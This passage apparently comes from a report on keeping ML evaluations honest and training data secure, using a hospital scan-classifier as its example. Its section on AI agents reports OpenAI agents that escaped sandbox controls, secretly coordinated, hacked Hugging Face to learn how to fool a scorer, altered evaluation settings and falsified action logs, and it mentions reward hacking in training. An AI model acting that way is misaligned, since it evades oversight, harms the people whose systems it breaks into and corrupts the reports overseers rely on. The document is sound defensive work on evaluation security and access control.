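Locking the files is not enough, because every score reveals something about the answers. Imagine a person who submits k sets of random guesses to a test of n two-way questions. Each set deserves 50 per cent, but some will do better by luck. On average, the best score exceeds 50 per cent by at most

√(ln k / 2n)

To derive the formula, let X be the amount by which one set's score exceeds one half. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of e^(λX) is at most e^(λ²/8n) for any positive λ. The largest of k such terms is at most their sum, so the expected best excess is at most (ln k)/λ + λ/8n. This bound is smallest when λ is √(8n ln k), which gives the formula.

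With 1,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the bound is 5.9 percentage points. With 100,000 questions and the same number of submissions, it is 0.6 points. The number of submissions matters much less. A million submissions to the 1,000-question test would raise the bound only to 8.3 points.

The same person could do better than picking the luckiest set of guesses by keeping every set that scored above 50 per cent and taking a majority vote on each question. With 1,000 random sets and 1,000 questions, the vote would get about 71 per cent right without the person ever looking at a question, because the scores reveal part of the answer key. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, observe that the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can grow in proportion to √k, far faster than √(ln k).

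Developers try many versions of a model that differ mostly by chance, and they keep the one with the best score.

### Limiting what each score reveals

Competition organisers usually limit how often people can submit, and some round the scores. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, also divides its test sets in two. One part produces the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other produces the final ranking. Blum and Hardt note that this protects the final ranking but leaves scores on the public leaderboard open to inflation.

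*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a "reusable holdout". A program sits between the developers and the held-out data, and compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If a hospital model scores 95 per cent on the training scans and 94.6 on the held-out ones, the program repeats the 95, so the developers learn only that the two scores roughly agree. If the held-out score is 88, the program reports 88 plus a little random noise, which hides the contribution of any single scan, and counts the disclosure against a fixed limit.

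The developers can choose their queries however they like, but this method stops protecting against overfitting after a limited number of bad hypotheses. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), that number grows with the square of the size of the held-out set, so a set ten times as large would tolerate about a hundred times as many.

Blum and Hardt's simpler method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than a set margin, and rounds the reported score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the hospital's best score so far is 93. If the next version scores 94.2, its developers see 94. If it scores 93.4, they see 93 again and can't tell whether their change helped slightly or did nothing.

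This works because the announced score can rise only a limited number of times, however many versions someone submits. With a margin of one point, it can rise at most about a hundred times between 0 and 100 per cent. Blum and Hardt count the possible sequences of announcements under this rule and show that there are too few to mislead a developer by much. In the worst case the error is on the order of (ln k / n)^(1/3), and no method can do better than (ln k / n)^(1/2).

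The guarantee is weak for a small test set. With 1,000 submissions, and ignoring constants, the cube-root formula gives an error of around 20 percentage points for 1,000 scans and around 4 for 100,000. But the Ladder did well in practice. On the real submissions to one Kaggle competition, its leaderboard showed no statistically significant differences from Kaggle's own. It also withstood a deliberate attack that badly distorted Kaggle's scores.

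These limits assume that the organiser knows who is making each submission. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if one participant holds M accounts, the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to M. If someone had thirty accounts, the organiser would have to collect thirty times as much test data for the same accuracy.

### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

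The ImageNet challenge was an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Entrants sent their answers for 100,000 test images to a server, which returned a score. The rules allowed two submissions a week, but a team at the Chinese company Baidu used about thirty accounts.

In a notice, ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. More than 40 of the submissions came within five days in March. The organisers noticed on 14 May, told the team that its results were not directly comparable with others', and asked Baidu to stay out of the challenge for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake, and Baidu later dismissed the scientist responsible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist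 responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

AIwire (2015) gives error rates of 4.94 per cent for Microsoft and 4.8 for Google, both in February, and 4.58 for Baidu in May, a lead of only 0.22 points over Google. If someone tested 200 equally good and unrelated models with an error rate of about 4.6 per cent on 100,000 images, luck would improve the best result by at most about 0.2 points on average, almost exactly Baidu's lead. The Baidu team's models were presumably closely related and made many of the same mistakes, so luck alone probably gave them less. But the organisers pointed out that the team could also use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further, an advantage this estimate leaves out.

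The server enforced its limit on each account and nobody broke into it, but the team had more accounts than the organisers assumed. A limit on test queries therefore has to apply to the whole team, including its programs. In the hospital group, a data scientist and their coding agent should share one allowance.

### Did years of reuse do much harm?

By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same few public test sets for most of a decade, and many expected the scores to be badly inflated. To check this, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy was lower on the new test sets than on the originals, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10.

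However, the models ranked in almost the same order on the new images as on the old ones, and the better models usually led by an even larger margin. If developers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test sets, the newest models should have lost most of their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little sign of substantial overfitting. One likely explanation is that competitors build similar models, so a thousand submissions behave more like a few dozen independent ones.

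This evidence weakens the case for elaborate safeguards such as the Ladder when the people submitting are honest and the test set is large. It weakens that case much less for a test set of 1,000 scans in a company where bonuses depend on the score. The evidence also comes from contests whose organisers kept the final answers hidden, or from image classifiers that had not trained on the test images.

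Developers of language models often cannot be sure that a model has not already seen the test questions, because they train on text from the web, where people post and discuss them. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test of school mathematics. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, though the strongest models of the time lost little. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some tasks.

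Repeated testing also matters for language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. Some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena has no fixed answer key to memorise, but choosing the luckiest of 27 versions still inflates the score, as it would on a fixed test.

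### AI agents as readers

A language model that can run commands may also go looking for the test itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

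OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages, and that around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

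By then the agents hardly needed the answers, because within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed the scoring program would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the attack an elaborate cover-up.

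The check the agents guarded against did not exist in OpenAI's version of the scorer, so the attack earned them no extra points. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI first said that the models were looking for test solutions, and its August report still names this search as a primary cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues have better evidence about the attack itself, because they analysed the agents' written reasoning in more than a thousand transcripts. However, a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives its behaviour, and their investigation mostly covered a single week.

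Some of the agents also copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, according to OpenAI. A developer who later gathers training text from the web could include this data by accident, and the next model would then be trained on the test. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. An evaluator who relies on such records to detect cheating needs to store them where the agent has no write access.

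On 19 July, five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code inside OpenAI's own systems, according to an OpenAI account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*. An agent that can change settings may be able to alter the measurement itself, which is worse than knowing how the measurement works.

Other developers share OpenAI's problem. According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

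Weak limits during training may make such behaviour more likely later. OpenAI describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package during training, but instead found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and OpenAI thinks rewarding this kind of cheating may have contributed to what happened in July. Answer keys therefore need protection from the model in training tasks as well as in tests.

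The hospital's scan-sorting model cannot do any of this because it can only output "urgent" or "not urgent". But if the coding agent runs under a data scientist's account that can read the test labels, it might use them when told to raise the accuracy. The simplest protection is to give neither the data scientist nor the agent access to the labels and to have the evaluation team run the test on a separate system.

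### How do benchmarks keep questions private?

The makers of many benchmarks, or shared tests, now publish some questions and withhold others. The public questions show developers what the test is like. If a model does much better on them than on comparable private ones, it was probably trained on the public questions or tuned to them.

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions released in 2025, has 2,500 public questions and a further private set to check for overfitting.

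The ARC Prize Foundation uses three levels of secrecy for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles released in 2025. Anyone can read the 120 public evaluation puzzles. The foundation tests commercial models on another 120 "semi-private" puzzles. These models run on their developers' computers, so the foundation has to send the puzzles there, and a developer could in principle record them. It reserves a final 120 puzzles for contest entries that run on the organisers' side without an internet connection, and the entrants never see them.

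Limits on access to a test set can be harder to arrange when an AI developer pays for it. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to produce 300 problems for FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark, and received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 of them so that it could check whether a model does suspiciously well on the rest. But a model whose true accuracy is 50 per cent will often score anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent on 50 problems by chance, so the check would detect only a large amount of overfitting.

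Private questions also become less secret with use. Each test of a commercial model exposes them to one more company, and each published score reveals a little about the answers. Organisers who want to use a private set for years have to keep writing new questions.

### Who checks a secret test?

A serious drawback of secrecy is that a test may be full of mistakes that outsiders cannot find. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that published research contradicts about 29 per cent of the answers. FutureHouse could check them because the questions were public. OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, also a public test, and found that more than half of the audited tasks had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions.

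Label errors can let a contaminated model outscore a perfect one. If 30 of the hospital's 1,000 test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 97 per cent, while a model that has memorised the labels scores 100. Outsiders who cannot see the labels cannot tell why the contaminated model scored higher.

Organisers can have test questions checked without publishing them by giving a few independent reviewers access. The July investigation used a similar arrangement, although its reviewers were studying agents' behaviour rather than checking test questions. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the reviewers could publish the general terms of the arrangement and say whether they thought anything important was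 missing.

The host still kept a lot of control. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on a limited set of questions, which excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors for longer assessments inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

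The hospital group could ask two outside radiologists to read the 1,000 test scans on its premises, without copying them or seeing the existing labels. Their disagreements with the labels would show the group where to look for mistakes. Each reviewer is one more person who might leak something, but two readers who have no part in building the model add little risk.

Correcting wrong labels in the test set requires permission to change it. The person who makes the corrections should not know which of them would help the current model. Afterwards, the evaluation team has to score the older models again on the corrected test set, because otherwise a rise from 93 to 95 per cent could come entirely from the new labels.

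## How are permissions over datasets designed and enforced?

The people and programs in the hospital example need different rights over the same scans. Engineers usually plan such rights with an access matrix. In Lampson's *Protection* (1971), the matrix has a row for each person or program and a column for each protected thing, such as a file. Each cell lists what that person or program may do to that thing, for example "read" or "write", and an empty cell means no access.

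Lampson's matrix also records who can grant rights. The owner of a file can give anyone any right over it. Other rights can carry a "copy flag", which lets the holder pass them on. Lampson included the flag because people need to stop an untested program that works for them from giving away access. The hospital group has this problem with its AI coding agent, which may need to read some scans but should not be able to pass on that right.

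Most cells in the grid are empty, so computers rarely store all of it. Many systems attach an access list to each file, naming who may use it. Others give each program a set of capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name a file and the rights over it. An access list makes it easy to see who can read the test set, while a program's capabilities show everything that program can reach. The storage link that exposed Microsoft's 38 terabytes worked much like a capability, because anyone who held it could use it. But anyone can paste a link into an email, whereas Lampson's capabilities sat in memory that only the operating system could write to.

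### Roles and attributes

Filling in the grid person by person is slow and leads to mistakes when people join or leave. Role-based access control gives rights to a role, such as "labeller", and assigns people to it. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, explain that this suits organisations where people change jobs more often than the jobs themselves change. It also helps with separation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. For example, the hospital group could bar anyone from being both a data scientist and an evaluator.

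Roles work poorly when access depends on conditions. For example, a labeller should see only one batch of scans, and only until the contract ends. If every combination of batch and end date needs its own role, an organisation can end up with thousands of roles, which Kuhn and colleagues call a "role explosion".

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) defines attribute-based access control as checking attributes of the requester, the data, the operation and sometimes the circumstances against a policy. For example, a rule could let labellers read a scan if its batch number matches their assignment and their contract is still running. However, it is hard to work out what a particular employee can access, because someone may have to run a large set of rules in the same order as the system does. The attributes also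 have to be correct, since a clerk who types the wrong batch number gives a labeller access to the wrong patients' scans.

Kuhn and colleagues recommend combining roles with attribute-based rules. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations, each of which might need its own role or rule. If four attributes rarely change and six change often, the organisation needs at most 2^4 = 16 roles for the first set and 2^6 = 64 rules for the second. In one version, a role sets the maximum access a person can have and the rules can only reduce it, so a reviewer can find the worst case by reading the role. For the hospital's labellers, though, the worst case would still be access to every scan in the store, so the group would depend heavily on the batch rule working.

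### Can secret data produce a public model?

Permissions that look reasonable one at a time can be unsafe together. If the coding agent can read patients' scans and also write to a public website, it can publish the scans. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began a mathematical treatment of this problem for military computers that held both secret and less secret files.

Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, gave each program a current security level, c. The program may read a file only if the file's level is at most c. It may append to a file, meaning add to it without reading it, only if the file's level is at least c. For full write access, which includes reading, the levels must be equal. Information can therefore move to files at the same level or a higher one, but never to a lower one. (Bell also used categories, such as projects, which work similarly.)

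Suppose the scans have level 2 and public files have level 0. A training job that reads the scans must run at level 2 or above, so the model it writes must also have level 2 or above. The hospital group could not publish that model without an exception. Bell allowed exceptions for "trusted" programs, but only if someone had shown that they would not leak secrets. This is feasible for a program that counts scans but much harder for a training job, because a model can retain parts of its training data.

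The Bell–LaPadula model does not stop poisoning. It lets a labeller with no clearance append to the most secret dataset, because appending reveals nothing to the labeller. *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, explains that a program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but it can write bad data without reading anything.

### Can untrusted data produce a trusted model?

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) reverses the read and write rules used to protect confidentiality. Files get a higher integrity level if tampering with them would do more damage, and programs get a higher level if their users are more trustworthy. Under Biba's strict policy, a program may read only files at its own level or above and write only files at its own level or below.

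A training job cannot satisfy both rules if it learns from data less trusted than the model it should produce. Suppose labels from the outside firm have level 1 and a model fit for patients needs level 3. The job must run at level 1 or below to read the labels, but at level 3 or above to write the model.

Passing the data through more programs doesn't help. If each program in a chain reads one file and writes the next, then

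level of file written ≤ level of program ≤ level of file read

holds at every step, so the last file can never have a higher level than the first. This is a fair description of poisoning, since a model trained on unreliable labels is unreliable however well the hospital guards its training computers. But as a working rule it would stop almost every machine-learning project, because most training data starts out less trustworthy than the model is supposed to be.

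Biba also described looser policies. Under the "low-water mark" policy, the training job could read the labels, but its level would then fall to 1 and it could no longer write the trusted model. Biba conceded that this has "rather disagreeable behavior", because programs can lose access to files they need and have to be restarted. The "ring" policy lets programs read anything and makes them responsible for checking what they read. Biba suggested another version that blocks nothing and records, for each file, the least trusted data that could have influenced it. A hospital could usefully keep such a record for its models, though most models would soon be marked at the lowest level.

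In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson found a more practical answer in bookkeeping. They observed that companies can trust their accounts, even though the entries often begin with an outsider's invoice, because clerks change the accounts only through fixed procedures, and different people order the goods, receive them and pay for them.

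In the Clark–Wilson model, only certified programs can change trusted data. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and separate checks confirm that the data is consistent. The programs record every change in an append-only log. Whoever certifies a program may not run it. A certified program may turn untrusted input into trusted data, but only if, for every possible input, it either makes a valid change or rejects the input.

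The hospital group could certify its cleaning job this way. The job would read the firm's labels, reject damaged files and scans that two labellers disagree on, and write the rest to a curated set. The training job would read only that set. If the curated set has the same integrity level as the model, the training job satisfies even Biba's strict policy, and only the cleaning job needs an exception.

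The requirement to cover "every possible input" is hard to meet. Engineers can show that a cleaning job rejects unreadable images, but nobody can show that it rejects every poisoned one. Clean-label attacks, for instance, would get past both labellers. Labels have no test comparable to an accountant's check that debits equal credits. The hospital therefore learns from certification which checks a scan has passed, but not whether the scan is safe.

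Certification has to cover the training code as well, since whoever edits that code can change labels without touching the curated set.

### A permission table for the hospital

The table below applies the Clark–Wilson approach and least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. "Code" covers the import, cleaning and training programs. A dash means no access.

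| | Raw scans | Labels | Curated set | Test set | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import program | Add | – | – | – | Run approved version |
| Labeller | Read own batch | Add for own batch | – | – | – |
| Cleaning job | Read | Read | Add new version | – | Run approved version |
| Data scientist | Read, no download | Read, no download | Read, no download | – | Propose; approve others' changes |
| AI coding agent | – | – | Read a sample during one task | – | Read and propose |
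| Training job | – | – | Read | – | Run approved version |
| Scoring service | – | – | – | Read | – |
| Evaluation team | – | – | – | Correct labels, two people together | – |
| Data engineer | Emergency only | Emergency only | Emergency only | – | Propose; approve others' changes |

Nobody can alter a raw scan. The import program can add scans but cannot read or replace them, so an attacker who takes it over could send in bad scans but could not download the existing ones. Labellers have to see the scans they label, and the cleaning job has to read every raw scan. Data scientists need to see raw scans to find out why some images fail. The coding agent and the training job use the curated set instead, while the scoring service and the evaluation team use the test set. The data engineer can keep the store running without opening patients' files.

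Each labeller's batch needs either its own folder or a database that checks access to each record separately. Biba pointed out that a system that controls access only to whole files cannot enforce a rule about parts of a file.

In the labels column, labellers can add labels but can't read anyone else's, which keeps second opinions independent. A labeller who makes a mistake adds a correction, and the earlier label stays in the store. The cleaning job reads the labels to combine them with the scans, and the data scientists read them to look for patterns of error. The import program brings in unlabelled scans, so it doesn't need access to this column. The agent and the training job get the labels they need from the curated set, and the evaluation side has its own. The data engineer again has access only in an emergency.

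The curated set changes only when the cleaning job adds a new version. A data scientist who finds a wrong label writes the correction into the cleaning code, and a second person reviews it before the job runs. This is slower than editing the label directly, but it leaves a record and ensures the change is reviewed. The training job can only read the set and saves its model elsewhere, so a bug in training cannot damage the data. Labellers and the import program cannot write to the set, because they could then bypass the cleaning step. The evaluation side needs no access to the curated set, and the data engineer has emergency access for repairs.

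To prepare the test set, the evaluation team picks the test patients before the first import and puts their scans in a separate store. The import program then skips those patients. Otherwise their scans would also be among the raw scans, where the data scientists could read them and the cleaning job could pass them on for training. After that, only the scoring service reads the test set. It takes a finished model and returns a score. In 1971, Lampson set readers the similar exercise of designing a grading program that allows students' programs at most three tries.

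Members of the evaluation team can start the scoring service, but none of them can open the labels alone. Two members together can get temporary access to correct a mistake. No other role in the table has access to the labels, including the data engineer, so someone on the evaluation team has to maintain the label store.

In the code column, data scientists and the data engineer can approve each other's changes but not their own. The agent can read the code and suggest changes. The import, cleaning and training programs run only versions that have passed review. Labellers do not need the code. The evaluation team keeps its scoring code separately, where the people whose model is being evaluated cannot edit it, and the scoring service runs only that code.

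No row includes a standing right to delete. If a patient's scans have to go, two people approve a temporary right for that task.

### The AI agent as an account holder

The coding agent gets its own account for each task, with rights that expire after, say, four hours. It writes and tests a cleaning script on 500 scans. A data scientist then reviews the script, and the cleaning job runs it on the full set. The agent has no right to delete records, so it cannot delete any even if it misunderstands its instructions.

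Someone other than the scientist who started the agent should review the change. That scientist gave the agent its instructions and would otherwise control both the change and its approval. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit software security group, recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying changes to the data and settings that shape an agent's behaviour.

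A small sample makes the agent less useful. If a file fault affects one scan in 10,000, about 95 per cent of random samples of 500 will contain no faulty scans. The agent's script may then fail on the full set, and someone will have to add a faulty scan to the sample and start again.

The agent should also have no internet access while it can read scans. Attackers can hide instructions in a file or web page, and an agent that follows them might send the scans out. Bell's rules lead to the same restriction, since a program that has read secret files may not write to public ones.

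Permissions on each account may not be enough when agents can communicate. Lampson noticed that the matrix's rules could not stop a subordinate program from cooperating with an independent one, "for example, from cheating on a test". Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages. The hospital group therefore has to control the network between agents as well as their access to the data.

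Many companies seem to be less careful. According to Techzine's *70 percent of organizations see AI as the biggest data risk*, the security vendor Thales reported in 2026 that AI systems are gaining broad access to company data, often under looser controls than human users.

### What does enforcement stop, and what does it cost?

Biba's report describes the ideal enforcer, a "reference monitor". It checks every request, nobody can tamper with it, and its designers can prove that it follows the policy. Real data stores rarely come with such a proof, so organisations use several barriers in case one fails.

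Separate storage accounts limit how much a stolen key or carelessly shared link can expose. OWASP recommends separate areas for collecting data, training models and building applications, each with its own access rights. Ordinary software developers can often work with fake data, but people who train models need real data, so their development systems need stronger protection than usual. If a scan takes up 10 megabytes and storage costs two US cents per gigabyte a month, a second copy of all one million scans costs about $200 a month. Staff time is the larger burden, because staff must configure each account and protect each extra copy.

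Short-lived credentials make stolen keys less useful. A training job might receive a key that works for an hour and request a new one before it expires. LiteLLM's published master key still worked five months later, whereas a one-hour key would have expired. But a thief can do a lot of damage in an hour, and an intruder who controls the job's computer can keep requesting new keys. If the service that issues keys breaks down, a week-long training run may also stop partway through.

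Besides entering a password, people can confirm their identity with a phone or security key. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends this for all access to data in the cloud. The extra step takes a few seconds and makes a stolen password much less useful. An unattended training job cannot complete this step, so it needs short-lived credentials instead.

Two-person approval stops an insider, or someone with a single stolen account, from acting alone. RAND recommends limiting who may start or change a training run, and a second approval would strengthen that limit. The main drawback is delay. If each review takes half a day and a data scientist needs four changes in sequence, the reviews take two days. Under that pressure, colleagues may start approving changes without reading them, which would leave the hospital with the delay but little protection.

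Emergency access lets a data engineer repair a broken data store at night without holding broad rights all year. The engineer opens a special account, an alarm alerts other staff, and the rights expire after a few hours. Someone must be available to respond to the alarm and check afterwards what the engineer did. This deters misuse more than it prevents it, because the engineer can still read or copy files before anyone reacts.

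A secure research environment lets data scientists analyse scans on a remote computer but not download them, and staff check any results before release. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on patients' records in England, restricts access further. Researchers write their programs using made-up data, and the platform runs the programs on the real records.

Such an environment prevents most casual copying, although someone can still photograph a screen. The hospital has to pay for powerful computers inside it, and its scientists may have to wait for new software or for permission to export a chart. Trained models are especially hard to release because staff can check a table of results for patients' details, but can't find them by inspecting millions of weights.

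With federated learning, the scans would stay in each hospital. Each hospital would train a copy of the model on its own scans and send only the updated weights to a central server, which would combine them. OWASP notes that this reduces the chance of all the data leaking but increases the chance of some of it leaking. A dishonest central server may be able to reconstruct records from the updates, and every participant has an opportunity to poison the model.

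Data normally has to be decrypted before a computer can use it. Hardware-protected computation, or confidential computing, protects the data during use. The processor sets aside an area called an enclave and encrypts its memory so that even the computer's administrator cannot read it. Before the hospital releases the key to its scans, the processor supplies cryptographic evidence of which program is running in the enclave. OWASP suggests using confidential computing to hide training data from the engineers who build the model.

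An enclave may slow computation only slightly. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead below 7 per cent for most typical language-model queries on Nvidia's protected graphics processors, though they tested finished models rather than training. The hospital would also need suitable hardware and staff who know how to use it. In 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from protected Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment, though it requires physical access to the machine. An enclave also does not protect a model from poisoned scans in its training data.

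### Why do permissions erode?

Permissions usually apply to the location where data is stored, so a copy takes on the permissions of the folder it is saved to. If a data scientist saves 20,000 scans to a project folder, the people who can open them might include twelve people with access to that folder, one of them a contractor who left in spring. The table above would still look correct because it does not mention the folder.

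Notebooks, interactive documents that combine code with its results, cause a similar problem. If a notebook displays a scan, the image can stay in the file after the scientist closes it, where anyone who receives the file can see it. Cloud notebooks also commonly run under a service account, so a person who can edit the notebook may be able to use all of that account's rights.

Access can spread through links and connected applications without an administrator's involvement. THE Journal's *Data Security Report Identifies Cloud Governance Gaps, AI Impact* (2025) cites a finding by the security vendor Varonis that 92 per cent of companies let users create public sharing links. Many of these links may be harmless. According to the same report, applications that nobody has used for months can continue to read data.

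The vendor Tenable found in 2025 that 9 per cent of publicly accessible cloud storage held sensitive data, including passwords and access keys (reported in ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively*).

Administrators are the hardest case because they can change the permissions themselves. Biba studied a system where anyone who could modify a folder could give themselves access to everything inside it, including all its subfolders. So a file's access list might name two people even though a dozen others could add themselves at any time.

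Modern cloud accounts have the same weakness. According to an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the vendor Intruder examined 3,000 organisations over the 12 months to July 2026 and found that 83 per cent of Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts had a policy that allowed privilege escalation, which means using limited rights to obtain greater ones. The figure does not show how many people in each account could do this, or whether anyone did.

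Programs and outside companies also accumulate permissions. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that in 18 per cent of organisations, AWS's AI services could immediately take on roles with seriously excessive permissions. It also found that 53 per cent of organisations had given third parties accounts that could assume highly risky permissions. In 14 per cent, such accounts exposed more than three-quarters of their cloud resources to outsiders. Tenable collected most of this data between April and October 2025, according to Digital IT News.

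Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) states that 98.4 per cent of organisations had not set up their own encryption keys for notebooks in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. These organisations do not control the keys, so they cannot cut off access to the data by withdrawing one. The provider's default encryption still applies, as the report acknowledges, so one of its headings overstates the problem by calling encryption "effectively absent".

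All these vendors sell products that find or fix such problems, and their customers may not be typical. Also, a single bad role is enough for a large organisation with thousands of them to be counted. More importantly for the hospital group, none of these figures measures how often the wrong person can read or change a training set. Still, they make it likely that an organisation that has never checked its permissions will find some it did not intend.

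In 1977, Biba suggested a program that lists everyone who could gain access to a file, including those who would first have to grant it to themselves. The hospital group could run such a program every week, and could also have the training job's account try to open the test set each night. If the attempt succeeds, somebody has changed a permission that the table depends on.

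## How are harmful changes noticed, limited and undone?

Permissions cannot stop a dishonest labeller or a thief with a labeller's password, so the hospital group also needs to spot bad changes, limit their effect on the model and restore clean data.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the training job hashes the label file and gets the value recorded last week, the labels haven't changed since then, though they may already have been wrong. An attacker who can rewrite both the labels and the recorded hash will go unnoticed, so the group must keep the hash somewhere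 the attacker can't change it.

A valid digital signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed exactly this version of a file. The signer's software computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature against the hash. NSA recommends signing the original dataset and having each person who revises it sign the revision. Someone who steals the private key can sign too, so the key should not be stored on the same computer as the data.

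A version history saves each state of a dataset under a fixed name. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes tools such as DVC and lakeFS that take these snapshots, so that the group can record which version a training run used. The group can also see what changed between two versions and restore the earlier one. The history is weak evidence on its own, though, because an administrator may be able to rewrite it.

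An append-only log is harder to rewrite if each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose someone alters entry 500. Its hash no longer matches the value in entry 501, so the forger has to rewrite entry 501 and then every later entry. If the group sends the newest hash to all its hospitals each night, they can detect a rewritten log by comparing hashes. The log then proves which account recorded which change and in what order, but not who was using the account.

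### One hash for a million scans

A single hash of the whole dataset shows that something has changed, but not what. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, can identify the altered scan.

Suppose the group has 1,048,576 (2^20) scans. It computes one hash for each scan from the scan's identifier, label and image. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288. After 20 rounds, one hash is left, called the root, and the group signs it. If anyone changes a label, that scan's hash changes, then the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root.

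An outside radiologist can check that one scan belongs to the signed version without downloading the others. The group sends the scan, its label, its position in the tree and 20 hashes, one for the neighbouring branch at each level. The radiologist's software hashes the scan's record, joins the result to the first neighbour's hash, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour up the tree. If the final hash equals the signed root, the scan and its label are part of the signed version. At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes total 640 bytes.

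Software finds an altered scan by comparing the old and new trees from the root down, following the branch where the hashes differ. If only one scan was altered, this takes 20 steps. The whole tree has about 2.1 million hashes and takes up 67 megabytes, compared with ten terabytes for the scans.

The training job should check the data against the signed root before using it. The NSA recommends aborting the training run and auditing the whole database if the check fails.

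### What does a signature not prove?

A signature shows who approved the data, but it doesn't show that the data is sound. If a labeller marks an urgent scan "not urgent" before anyone signs the labels, the hash tree will protect the wrong label just as well as the right ones.

An attacker who takes over the signing system can produce valid signatures. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a compromised build system can insert malicious code into its output and sign it as usual.

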